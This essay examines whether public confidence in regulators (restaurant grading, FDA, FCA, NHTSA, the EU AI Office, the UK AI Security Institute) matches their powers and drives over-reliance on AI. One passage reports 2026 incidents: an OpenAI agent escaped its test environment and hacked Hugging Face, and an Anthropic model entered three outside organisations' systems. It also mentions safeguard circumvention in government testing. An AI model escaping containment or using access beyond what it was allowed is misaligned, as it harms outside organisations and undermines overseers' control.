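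Diners still relied on the inspectors, but no longer treated every restaurant allowed to open as equally clean. This is similar to conditional trust in the game-theoretic models, except that diners used the grades to judge restaurants, not to judge the regulator. Restaurants had a financial reason to improve.

Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) dispute this in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that a large salmonella outbreak linked to eggs had struck Southern California before grading began, and that infections were already falling by the time it did, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

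| | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found much the same "effect" there, although no new grades had been introduced. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that their finding held in comparison with the rest of California, but acknowledged that the fall in cases in Los Angeles was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, but that would not easily explain why cases fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles in 1998. The end of the outbreak is a more convincing explanation, so the health benefit remains unproven. Ho and colleagues did not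 re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores.

Diners also have to understand what a rating means. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, asked 1,149 Californians to guess how many San Francisco restaurants with a given hygiene score had a "high risk" violation. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. The guesses below are from those who received no extra information about the scores.

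| Official score | Average guess | Actual share with a high-risk violation |
|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 13% | 0% |
| 86–90 | 18% | 27% |
| 81–85 | 22% | 76% |
| 71–75 | 33% | 91% |

About three-quarters of restaurants scoring 81 to 85 out of 100 had a serious problem, although such scores sound respectable. People trusted poor restaurants too much and the best ones slightly too little. When the researchers added the city's explanation of the scores, the average guess of the share with a serious problem in the 81–85 group rose only to 25%. A direct warning may work better. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones, and that adding an alert reduced them by a further 9%.

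Even diners who read the scores correctly may not avoid food poisoning. Powell and colleagues describe a study of more than 160,000 inspections in Tennessee that found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and other restaurants. An inspector who visits once or twice a year can record a dirty toilet or a fridge at the wrong temperature, but is unlikely to be there when a cook comes to work ill.

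## Whether public confidence in AI regulators matches what they can do

Confidence in a regulator leads people to over-rely on AI only if it exceeds what the regulator can do. A restaurant inspector may miss a sick cook but has at least visited the kitchen, whereas most people can't tell whether any official has examined a given AI system. Surveys measure how much people trust their governments to regulate AI, but rarely what people think regulators have already done, so they allow only a rough comparison between public confidence and regulators' actual powers.

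### How much people trust AI regulators

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 30-country Ipsos poll from spring 2025 in which, on average, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The table compares some of the poll's results with the share of people in Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey who thought current rules and safeguards were adequate.

| | Trust the government to regulate AI | Think current safeguards adequate |
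|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 52% |
| India | 65% | 73% |
| South Africa | 55% | 52% |
| Germany | 49% | 33% |
| Britain | 39% | 33% |
| Japan | 32% | 23% |
| United States | 31% | 29% |

The second column matters more for over-reliance. Someone who trusts the government to deal with AI eventually but believes that nothing protects them today, as many Singaporeans seem to, has no reason to stop checking AI output.

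As in the survey as a whole, some respondents in China and the United States thought the safeguards adequate without knowing of any AI law or policy. In China, 69% thought the safeguards adequate but only 49%, the highest share in any country, knew of a law or policy, so this group made up at least a fifth of respondents. In the United States, where fewer than 17% knew of one, the group made up at least 12%.

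The wording of a question changes the answer a good deal. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries that asked whether people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. The median was 55%, with a range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. About two-thirds or more of Germans said yes, compared with 49% in the Ipsos poll, and 44% of Americans did, compared with 31% in the Ipsos poll. The two surveys took place within months of each other, so opinion is unlikely to have moved that far. The results may differ because people think better of their "country" than of its government.

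In EU member states, the EU regulates AI alongside national governments. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 54% of people in nine member states trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. Across all 25 countries surveyed, the medians were 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Confidence also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively:

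| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 54% | 74% |

The White House changed hands between the two surveys, and Republicans became more confident while Democrats became much less confident. Both parties were judging the same government, so whether its ability to regulate AI rose or fell in those two years, one party's confidence moved in the wrong direction. Poushter and colleagues found a similar pattern abroad, where supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries.

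### Wanting regulation and trusting regulators

Polls from late 2026 show strong demand for AI regulation in the United States, but wanting regulation is different from having confidence in it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll by Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people that month, found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. People who think that are unlikely to assume that officials have already checked the chatbots they use.

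Navigator also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48%, a new federal agency similar to the FDA got 33%, and 17% of people trusted none of the bodies listed. Neither the group of experts nor the new agency exists as a regulator of AI in general, and trust in such a regulator can't make people less careful until they believe it exists.

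Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 14,239 people in seven countries, found that trust in government did not predict whether someone wanted AI regulated. People who thought AI was risky were more supportive of regulation, whatever they thought of their government. In Britain, 89% of people polled for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (TechRound, *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*). But 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*).

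### What people think is already regulated

Trust in a regulator therefore seems unlikely to cause over-reliance among British people. But a survey of young investors by the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator that had authorised London Capital & Finance, suggests otherwise, because many of them were wrong about what protection existed.

In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% of respondents mistakenly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. Another mistaken belief, held by 32%, was that the national compensation scheme or the financial ombudsman would compensate them if AI advice went wrong, and 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. Katten's *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors*, a law firm's summary, gives the sample as 666 UK investors aged 18 to 40. The FCA doesn't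 regulate general-purpose chatbots, but it probably would regulate tools built specifically to give financial advice, so respondents who had such a tool in mind were less mistaken than the 44% figure suggests.

An investor who holds both false beliefs may expect fewer errors and a smaller loss from each one, which gives them two reasons to skip a check.

The survey does not establish that these beliefs made anyone careless. The 38% who would invest on AI output alone could all be among the 44% who think it is regulated, or none of them could be. The FCA could find out by comparing the two groups. Most respondents also knew that AI can give inaccurate information (73%) and understood the need to check its sources (86%). If all these figures describe the whole sample, at least 24% both understood the need to check and thought it fine to invest on AI output alone.

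In Britain, 39% of people trust the government to regulate AI, but 44% of these young investors thought it already regulated the financial information AI provides. The samples differ, and someone can believe that the government regulates AI but does it badly. Still, a poll on general confidence could easily miss the specific false belief that leads someone to skip a check.

### Powers over AI in the EU, the US and the UK

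Whether public confidence in AI regulators matches their powers depends on the product and the country. Some regulators can keep an AI product off the market, while some official bodies that test AI can only ask developers to cooperate.

| | Can demand information | Examines products before release | Can stop a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (general-purpose models) | Yes | No | Yes |
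| FDA (AI medical devices) | Yes | Yes, except many low-risk devices | Yes |
| US government model testing | No | If the developer agrees | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | If the developer agrees | No |

The European Commission gained powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Instead, companies with the most capable models have a legal duty to look for serious dangers and limit them, and the AI Office can intervene if it thinks they have failed.

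The AI Office's first big test began with two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. During testing in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

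In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can't use its large fines against the kind of failure that prompted its first investigations.

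The AI Office is also small for what it has to do. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in five units. One unit works on AI safety and another on regulation and compliance, while others promote research and the use of AI. The main requirements for high-risk systems have also been postponed until at least December 2027, so Europeans who trust the EU to protect them from faulty recruitment software today are relying on rules that are not yet in force.

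In the United States, the FDA has much stronger powers over AI medical devices. Makers need its permission to sell most of these devices, and it can order a recall if one proves dangerous. By July 2025, its public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. Most had gone through clearance, a lighter process that often doesn't require a new trial in patients.

Researchers have tried to count how many authorised AI medical devices have public clinical evidence. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) and a randomised trial for only 22. Windecker and colleagues (2025) studied the FDA's summaries for 903 devices. About 56% reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that there had been none.

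A device without published evidence may still work well, because the FDA sees confidential test results and some software does simple jobs, such as measuring an organ on a scan. But doctors can't check unpublished evidence, so they have to trust the FDA's judgement. That is reasonable if the question is whether the device is fit for its stated use, but less so if they take clearance to mean that patients in a trial did better.

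The FDA's powers also depend on what a product is for. A general chatbot is not usually a medical device if its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosing or treating disease, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests some of the most advanced models by agreement with their developers. It can report that a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, but it can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The government review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary. Stanford HAI says federal policy has shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills, so an American's protection may increasingly depend on where they live.

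The British government has more experience of testing advanced models than most governments. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, whether they could escape human control, and how easily users can get round the models' safeguards. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models and found ways round the safeguards of every system it attacked.

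The institute isn't a regulator and can't block a model that does badly. It relies on developers for access before release, and it said from the start that its tests were not meant to designate any system as safe. A user who hears that the government "tested" a chatbot could easily miss these limits. The tests also cover rare and severe dangers, not the quality of everyday advice.

Britain may not get a stronger AI regulator soon. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) notes that the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. But in December 2025 the technology minister effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future, according to *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025). Existing regulators still have their own powers, and some are considering whether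 to use them more widely. *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (PYMNTS) reports that the FCA gave itself three to six months to decide whether to extend its regulatory perimeter to general-purpose AI. If the FCA does extend it, the 44% of young investors who thought AI financial information was regulated would be closer to the truth, but they would not necessarily be safer.

### Tesla and the 40% figure

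Even a regulator with strong powers can give people more reassurance than its work justifies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, can investigate defects and order recalls. In 2016 it investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a driver using it died in a collision with a lorry in Florida. It closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane.

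Tesla cited the figure in its own defence after another driver died in California in March 2018, writing that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. That May, NHTSA said it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was. It described its work as a "cursory" comparison of crash rates before and after installation, meant to check whether Autosteer was associated with more crashes and so needed further investigation. It had not established whether drivers were using Autosteer when they crashed.

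Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, had to sue to get the data. In 2019 it reported that the comparison itself was unsound. For many cars, Tesla's data did not show how far the car had travelled before Autosteer was installed, and NHTSA had left out miles that it couldn't place before or after installation. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a group of cars has 10 crashes in 10 million miles before Autosteer and 10 crashes in 10 million miles after it. The crash rate is 1 per million miles in both periods. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the records but all the earlier crashes are counted, the rates become

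before: 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 per million miles

after: 10 ÷ 10 = 1 per million miles

The crash rate seems to have fallen by 40%, although nothing changed.

Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage for both periods, and in these the crash rate was 59% higher after Autosteer was installed. Tesla objected that the firm had dropped most of the cars, which is a fair reason to doubt that Autosteer raised the crash rate by 59%. The firm itself was wary of the data. But Tesla's objection doesn't support the original 40% figure, which depended on the cars with missing mileage.

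Nobody measured whether drivers who heard the figure watched the road less. Some drivers did rely on Autopilot too much. When NHTSA closed a later investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also reported a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The agency had the power to correct the problem, but Tesla could quote the agency's figure as an official finding for more than a year before the agency explained how little work it had done to produce it.

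### Where confidence outruns capacity

The Commission, the US testing centre and the AI Security Institute do not check whether general chatbots' answers are right. If confidence in regulation means believing that an official has checked them, almost any confidence is too much. The clearest example of overconfidence is the young British investors who think AI financial information is regulated. People in India could be another. In a Pew survey, 71% said they had a lot of trust in their country to regulate AI, rather than some, which makes them more likely to trust it enough to stop checking answers themselves. India has no general AI regulator and has relied mainly on guidelines and existing laws. Singapore's high trust is harder to judge, because its regulators are widely considered competent but much of its AI guidance is voluntary.

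In the EU, public confidence is closer to what regulators can do. Some people may trust the Commission to investigate dangerous models, which it has begun to do, but anyone who trusts it to have approved the model they are using is mistaken. The surveys don't show which of these the 54% had in mind.

In the United States, the public may have less confidence in the regulation of AI medical devices than the regulator's abilities justify. Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. A patient who applies that view to all AI regulation might under-rely on AI by refusing a scan-reading tool that the FDA has examined and that did well in a randomised trial. Americans may trust the FDA more than the government in general, given how much they read into its approval of drugs, but polls about "the government" can't show whether they do.

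People can distrust AI regulation and still use AI. In the University of Southern California survey, 73% of people who used AI every day said the government was doing too little to regulate it. They may check its output carefully because they think nobody else does, or they may not think about regulators at all while they work. The survey didn't test either explanation. If they don't think about regulators, a better or worse regulator wouldn't change how much they check.

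A country with a low average can also have many trusting people; 31% of American adults is about 80 million people. According to OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), optimism about governments' use of AI is more closely correlated with trust in public institutions across individuals than across countries, so a country's average reveals little about the people in it who trust most. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 of 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, the least trusting country, the difference was 35 percentage points.

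Excited people probably use AI more. Navigator found that 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of those who used it rarely or never. Suppose that 30% of a population trusts the regulator and consults AI ten times a week, while the other 70% consults it four times a week. The trusting people's share of all consultations is then

(0.3 × 10) ÷ (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 52%

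In this example, fewer than a third of people trust the regulator, but they receive more than half of all AI answers. To find out how much misplaced confidence matters, researchers would have to measure how often people use AI as well as how many trust the regulator, and ask those who trust it what they believe it has checked.

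## Whether clearer information can stop misplaced trust

If people think a regulator has checked more than it has, the obvious remedy is to tell them what it checked. Explanations of fewer than 40 words changed many people's choices between drugs. But similar information may not help someone using an approved AI system, who has to work out which of its outputs are wrong rather than choose between two products.

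### Telling people to be sceptical

The simplest message is to be wary of whatever the AI produces. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested this message in four small experiments with 131 people in all. Participants sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated fakes, first alone and later with advice they believed came from an AI. Everyone read that the AI was very good but could make errors. One group also read that people can often sense such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, worsened in stages to 45%, and then recovered.

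The researchers scored how well people told the two categories apart. The table shows how much the advice changed their scores.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

Peters and Scharlau conclude in their abstract that the sceptical instruction worsened performance, but the overall difference was tiny, and both groups accepted the advice about equally often. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice. They may also have been hurt slightly less by wrong advice, though that difference could be due to chance. At most, the instruction slightly reduced over-reliance while slightly increasing under-reliance.

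General doubt about an AI can make its users less accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and a warning makes a user reject ten more of its outputs. If the user picks those ten at random, they lose about nine correct answers and gain about one. The warning improves accuracy only if more than half of the additional rejected outputs are wrong.

A warning might do more good if it made people check instead of guess. These participants could only look at the image again, but a chatbot user can often open a source. Timing may also matter, because the participants read the instruction only once, before they started. Peters and Scharlau cite another experiment in which disclaimers that stayed visible throughout a conversation with an AI did reduce over-reliance. Their own instruction did not mention official approval, so they did not test whether a warning can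 undo the reassurance people get from a regulator.

### Stating an AI system's limits

A warning could instead describe where a system tends to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK the results of an AI that examines pictures of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants first saw one of five introductions:

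- no examples of the AI's results;
- two confident results;
- two unconfident results;
- one confident and one unconfident result;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the result.

Each participant then rated the AI's results for 15 lesions. The AI made different mistakes in each of five sets of lesions, so the researchers could compare the effect of the introduction with the effect of the cases people saw. Participants who learned about the AI's sensitivity to small changes rated individual results differently from those who saw no examples, but not consistently. Their ratings of the system as a whole did not differ after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, such as a general tendency to trust AI.

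Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encountered mattered more than the introduction. Their most striking evidence is that, on average, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between a person's trust ratings and the AI's actual performance, while the introduction accounted for another 3%. But the set would greatly affect this gap even if nobody noticed the AI's mistakes. Someone who rated every result 70 out of 100 would have no gap with an AI that was right 70% of the time, and a 20-point gap with one that was right half the time. The two influences were much closer in the ratings themselves, where the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for another 5.4%.

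Participants' judgments did not improve over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to improve because the researchers did not tell participants which results were wrong. Participants also only gave ratings, so the study can't show whether stating a system's limits would stop someone from acting on a wrong diagnosis.

Disclosing a system's accuracy has worked better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to spot lies in transcripts from a game show. When they had a poor AI adviser and didn't know its quality, they did worse than they would have alone, but their performance recovered when they learned how effective it was. In the simulated market described earlier, from Erlei, Cau and colleagues' *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), people who could see each AI system's accuracy mostly avoided the bad ones. The resulting gain was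 large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

Even with more information, people relied on good systems less than they should have. Erlei and colleagues showed another group each system's accuracy and the quality of its data. These participants also avoided bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they could have. A regulator could publish accuracy figures too, but it would have to measure accuracy, which the bodies that test general chatbots do not do.

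### Grades instead of a single mark

A pass-or-fail mark doesn't show whether a product is excellent or barely passed. Pfeuffer tested traffic-light labels on fictional fridges and voice assistants. The labels showed whether a product met seven EU criteria for trustworthy AI to a low, intermediate or high degree. Participants trusted products with better grades more, had stronger intentions to use them and would pay more for them. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the best-graded products more, and the worst-graded ones less, than other participants did.

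The products were fictional and participants never used one or saw it fail, so the experiment can't show whether the grades made people's trust more accurate. Pfeuffer also did not tell participants the cutoffs between grades, and believes that objective criteria for setting them do not yet exist. A single grade for seven criteria can hide what a user most needs to know. One product might get a yellow light because it protects data well but gives poor answers, and another for the opposite reason.

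If grades were compulsory, a bad product could no longer pass as average by going unlabelled. But people can misread grades too. Some Californians, for example, thought a hygiene score of 81 to 85 was respectable.

### Saying what an approval covers

People seem to notice what a certificate covers. In Kahdan, Stead and Salge's *How to Certify AI* (2024), users found a certificate for a high-risk AI application more trustworthy if it covered the application itself than if it covered how the company developed or managed its AI. For low-risk applications, a certificate for the company's management of AI seemed to work best.

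However, describing what a label covers can make it more impressive. In the experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the label that listed seven requirements raised trust more than the plain one. They did not test a label that listed what it left out. The cancer patients' misunderstanding of "conditionally approved" suggests that a statement should name the missing tests, not just the product's legal status. A chatbot's label could read: "The government tested whether this model can help with cyberattacks. It did not test the model's medical advice." OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect* recommends explaining a certificate's scope and limits, but the paper's experiment did not test such explanations.

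Certifiers also have to state when an approval applied. According to OwnYourAI's summary of interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users, the experts wanted certifiers to check a system again whenever it changed, while the lay users preferred annual reviews. If a developer updates its system every month, eleven unexamined versions could carry the certificate before the next annual review. Both groups wanted transparency, but about different details, so one statement may not suit everybody. The interviews did not test whether meeting these preferences would make people do more checking themselves.

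Certifiers could widen a certificate to match what people already assume it covers, instead of explaining that it is narrow. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose that independent certifiers assess what happens to people when a system is in use, not just how its developer built it or how it scores in tests. They doubt that voluntary disclosure is enough, because a company that documents its weaknesses helps its rivals and anyone who wants to sue it. They support their proposal with argument and comparisons with certification in other industries, not with an experiment on users. If people trusted such a certificate more than today's labels, a careless certifier could do more harm.

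### Warnings about what lies outside the perimeter

Financial regulators already warn people about products they don't oversee. The FCA issued *Consumers warned to beware of risky mini-bonds and loan notes* after Woodville Consultants failed in 2026. The company funded lawsuits with money raised from the public through unregulated loan notes. The notice warns that scammers use "halo" associations to seem legitimate, for instance by pointing out that an FCA-regulated firm helps with the administration. It also says that investors who lose money are unlikely to get compensation unless they dealt with an authorised firm and their claim concerns a regulated activity.

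The FCA advises ordinary investors to invest only through regulated firms and to use its online Firm Checker. This should help them avoid unauthorised firms, but London Capital & Finance was authorised, so anyone who checked only that would have been reassured. To prevent a halo effect, a warning has to make people ask about the product as well as the firm.

The FCA had issued more than 1,200 warnings that year by the time of the notice, which gives no figures on whether they changed what people bought. More than 11,000 people invested in London Capital & Finance's bonds despite receiving warnings that the FCA did not regulate the bonds. That doesn't prove the warnings failed, because nobody counted the people they put off. The FCA could test its warnings by showing one to a random half of the people who look up a firm, then asking both halves whether they invested.

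Besides issuing warnings, the FCA has since 2021 banned firms from marketing speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors. Sellers get round the ban by encouraging people to certify themselves as wealthy or experienced, and the FCA has asked the government to review the exemptions that allow this.

### The cost of too much doubt

Warnings can also make people doubt approvals that deserve their trust. One such approval is the web seal, a mark that an outside body awards to a website for protecting customers' data. In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (*Why So Skeptical?*, 2024) found that participants became sceptical if a seal seemed unreliable or the body behind it lacked credibility. Sceptical participants suspected the website's owner of trying to manipulate them, trusted the owner less and felt less protected.

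Such scepticism is sometimes justified. Lins and colleagues describe how the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, fined the seal company TRUSTe $200,000 because more than 1,000 websites had displayed its privacy seal without an adequate assessment. Nearly half of those interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* worried that AI labels would be subjective, for instance because someone might bribe the body awarding them.

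Customers who feel less protected by a good seal lose reassurance that was justified. Their doubt may help catch errors if it leads them to check for themselves, but it wastes the certifier's work if they avoid a good product instead. Lins and colleagues studied what people thought of the websites' owners, not whether those people started checking for themselves.

In the earlier example of a £2 check, checking every output costs the user £1.10 more than skipping the check if the regulator is effective, and saves £5.20 if it is not. A warning that made everyone check would therefore save money overall only if more than about 17% of outputs came from systems under ineffective regulators. A warning that named those systems would avoid the unnecessary checks.

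### Informing users compared with other remedies

To compare remedies using the same example, suppose that a user is 90% sure the regulator is effective and so skips the check, but the regulator is ineffective and 8% of outputs are wrong. Each wrong output the user follows costs £100.

| Remedy | Result | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user skips the check | £8.00 |
| Tell the user that the regulator is ineffective | The user makes the £2 check, which finds 90% of errors | £2.80 |
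| Cut the cost of the check to 50p | The user checks, though still overconfident | £1.30 |
| Have a large buyer test the system for £10,000, spread over 100,000 outputs | The buyer switches to a system that is wrong 1% of the time | £1.10 |
| Make the regulator effective | The error rate falls to 1% | £1.00, plus the cost of better regulation |

These figures assume that every remedy works. If only a quarter of users read the message about the regulator and acted on it, the average cost would fall only to £6.70. A cheaper check doesn't depend on changing anyone's opinion of the regulator, but it has to find enough errors to justify its price. This user would expect a 50p check that found only 20% of errors to save just 34p, so they would skip it.

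A buyer's test can protect thousands of people who never hear about it, but only if the buyer knows how to test, and even professionals may not. In a survey of 56 venture capital investors cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% thought that companies with better responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Banks, lawyers and auditors may also see warning signs that customers can't, which is why the FCA asks them to report suspicious investments.

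People who think trust in regulators replaces users' own checks have the most reason to favour clear statements of what regulation covers. They would want users to see these statements when deciding whether to check, because a notice on a regulator's website would not reach someone who never consciously thinks about the regulator.

People who think it reasonable to rely on a regulator would rather strengthen the regulator and have experts and large buyers check on users' behalf, so that users are justified in not checking. Knowles and Richards feared that explaining AI to the public could make people feel they had to judge it themselves, and a stream of warnings might have the same effect. Information about the regulator's own record would still help the journalists and buyers who hold it to account.

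If regulators have little to do with over-reliance, correcting people's beliefs about regulators won't make anyone check AI outputs more, and making checks quicker and easier is the better remedy. People who hold this view could still support a stronger regulator, since fewer wrong outputs would reach users even if nobody changed their behaviour.

The right remedy also depends on who is at risk. An easier check could help the GP, but the job applicant can't see the software that sorts her application. Telling her that no official has examined it would correct her belief without giving her any way to protect herself. She needs the employer or a regulator to test it.
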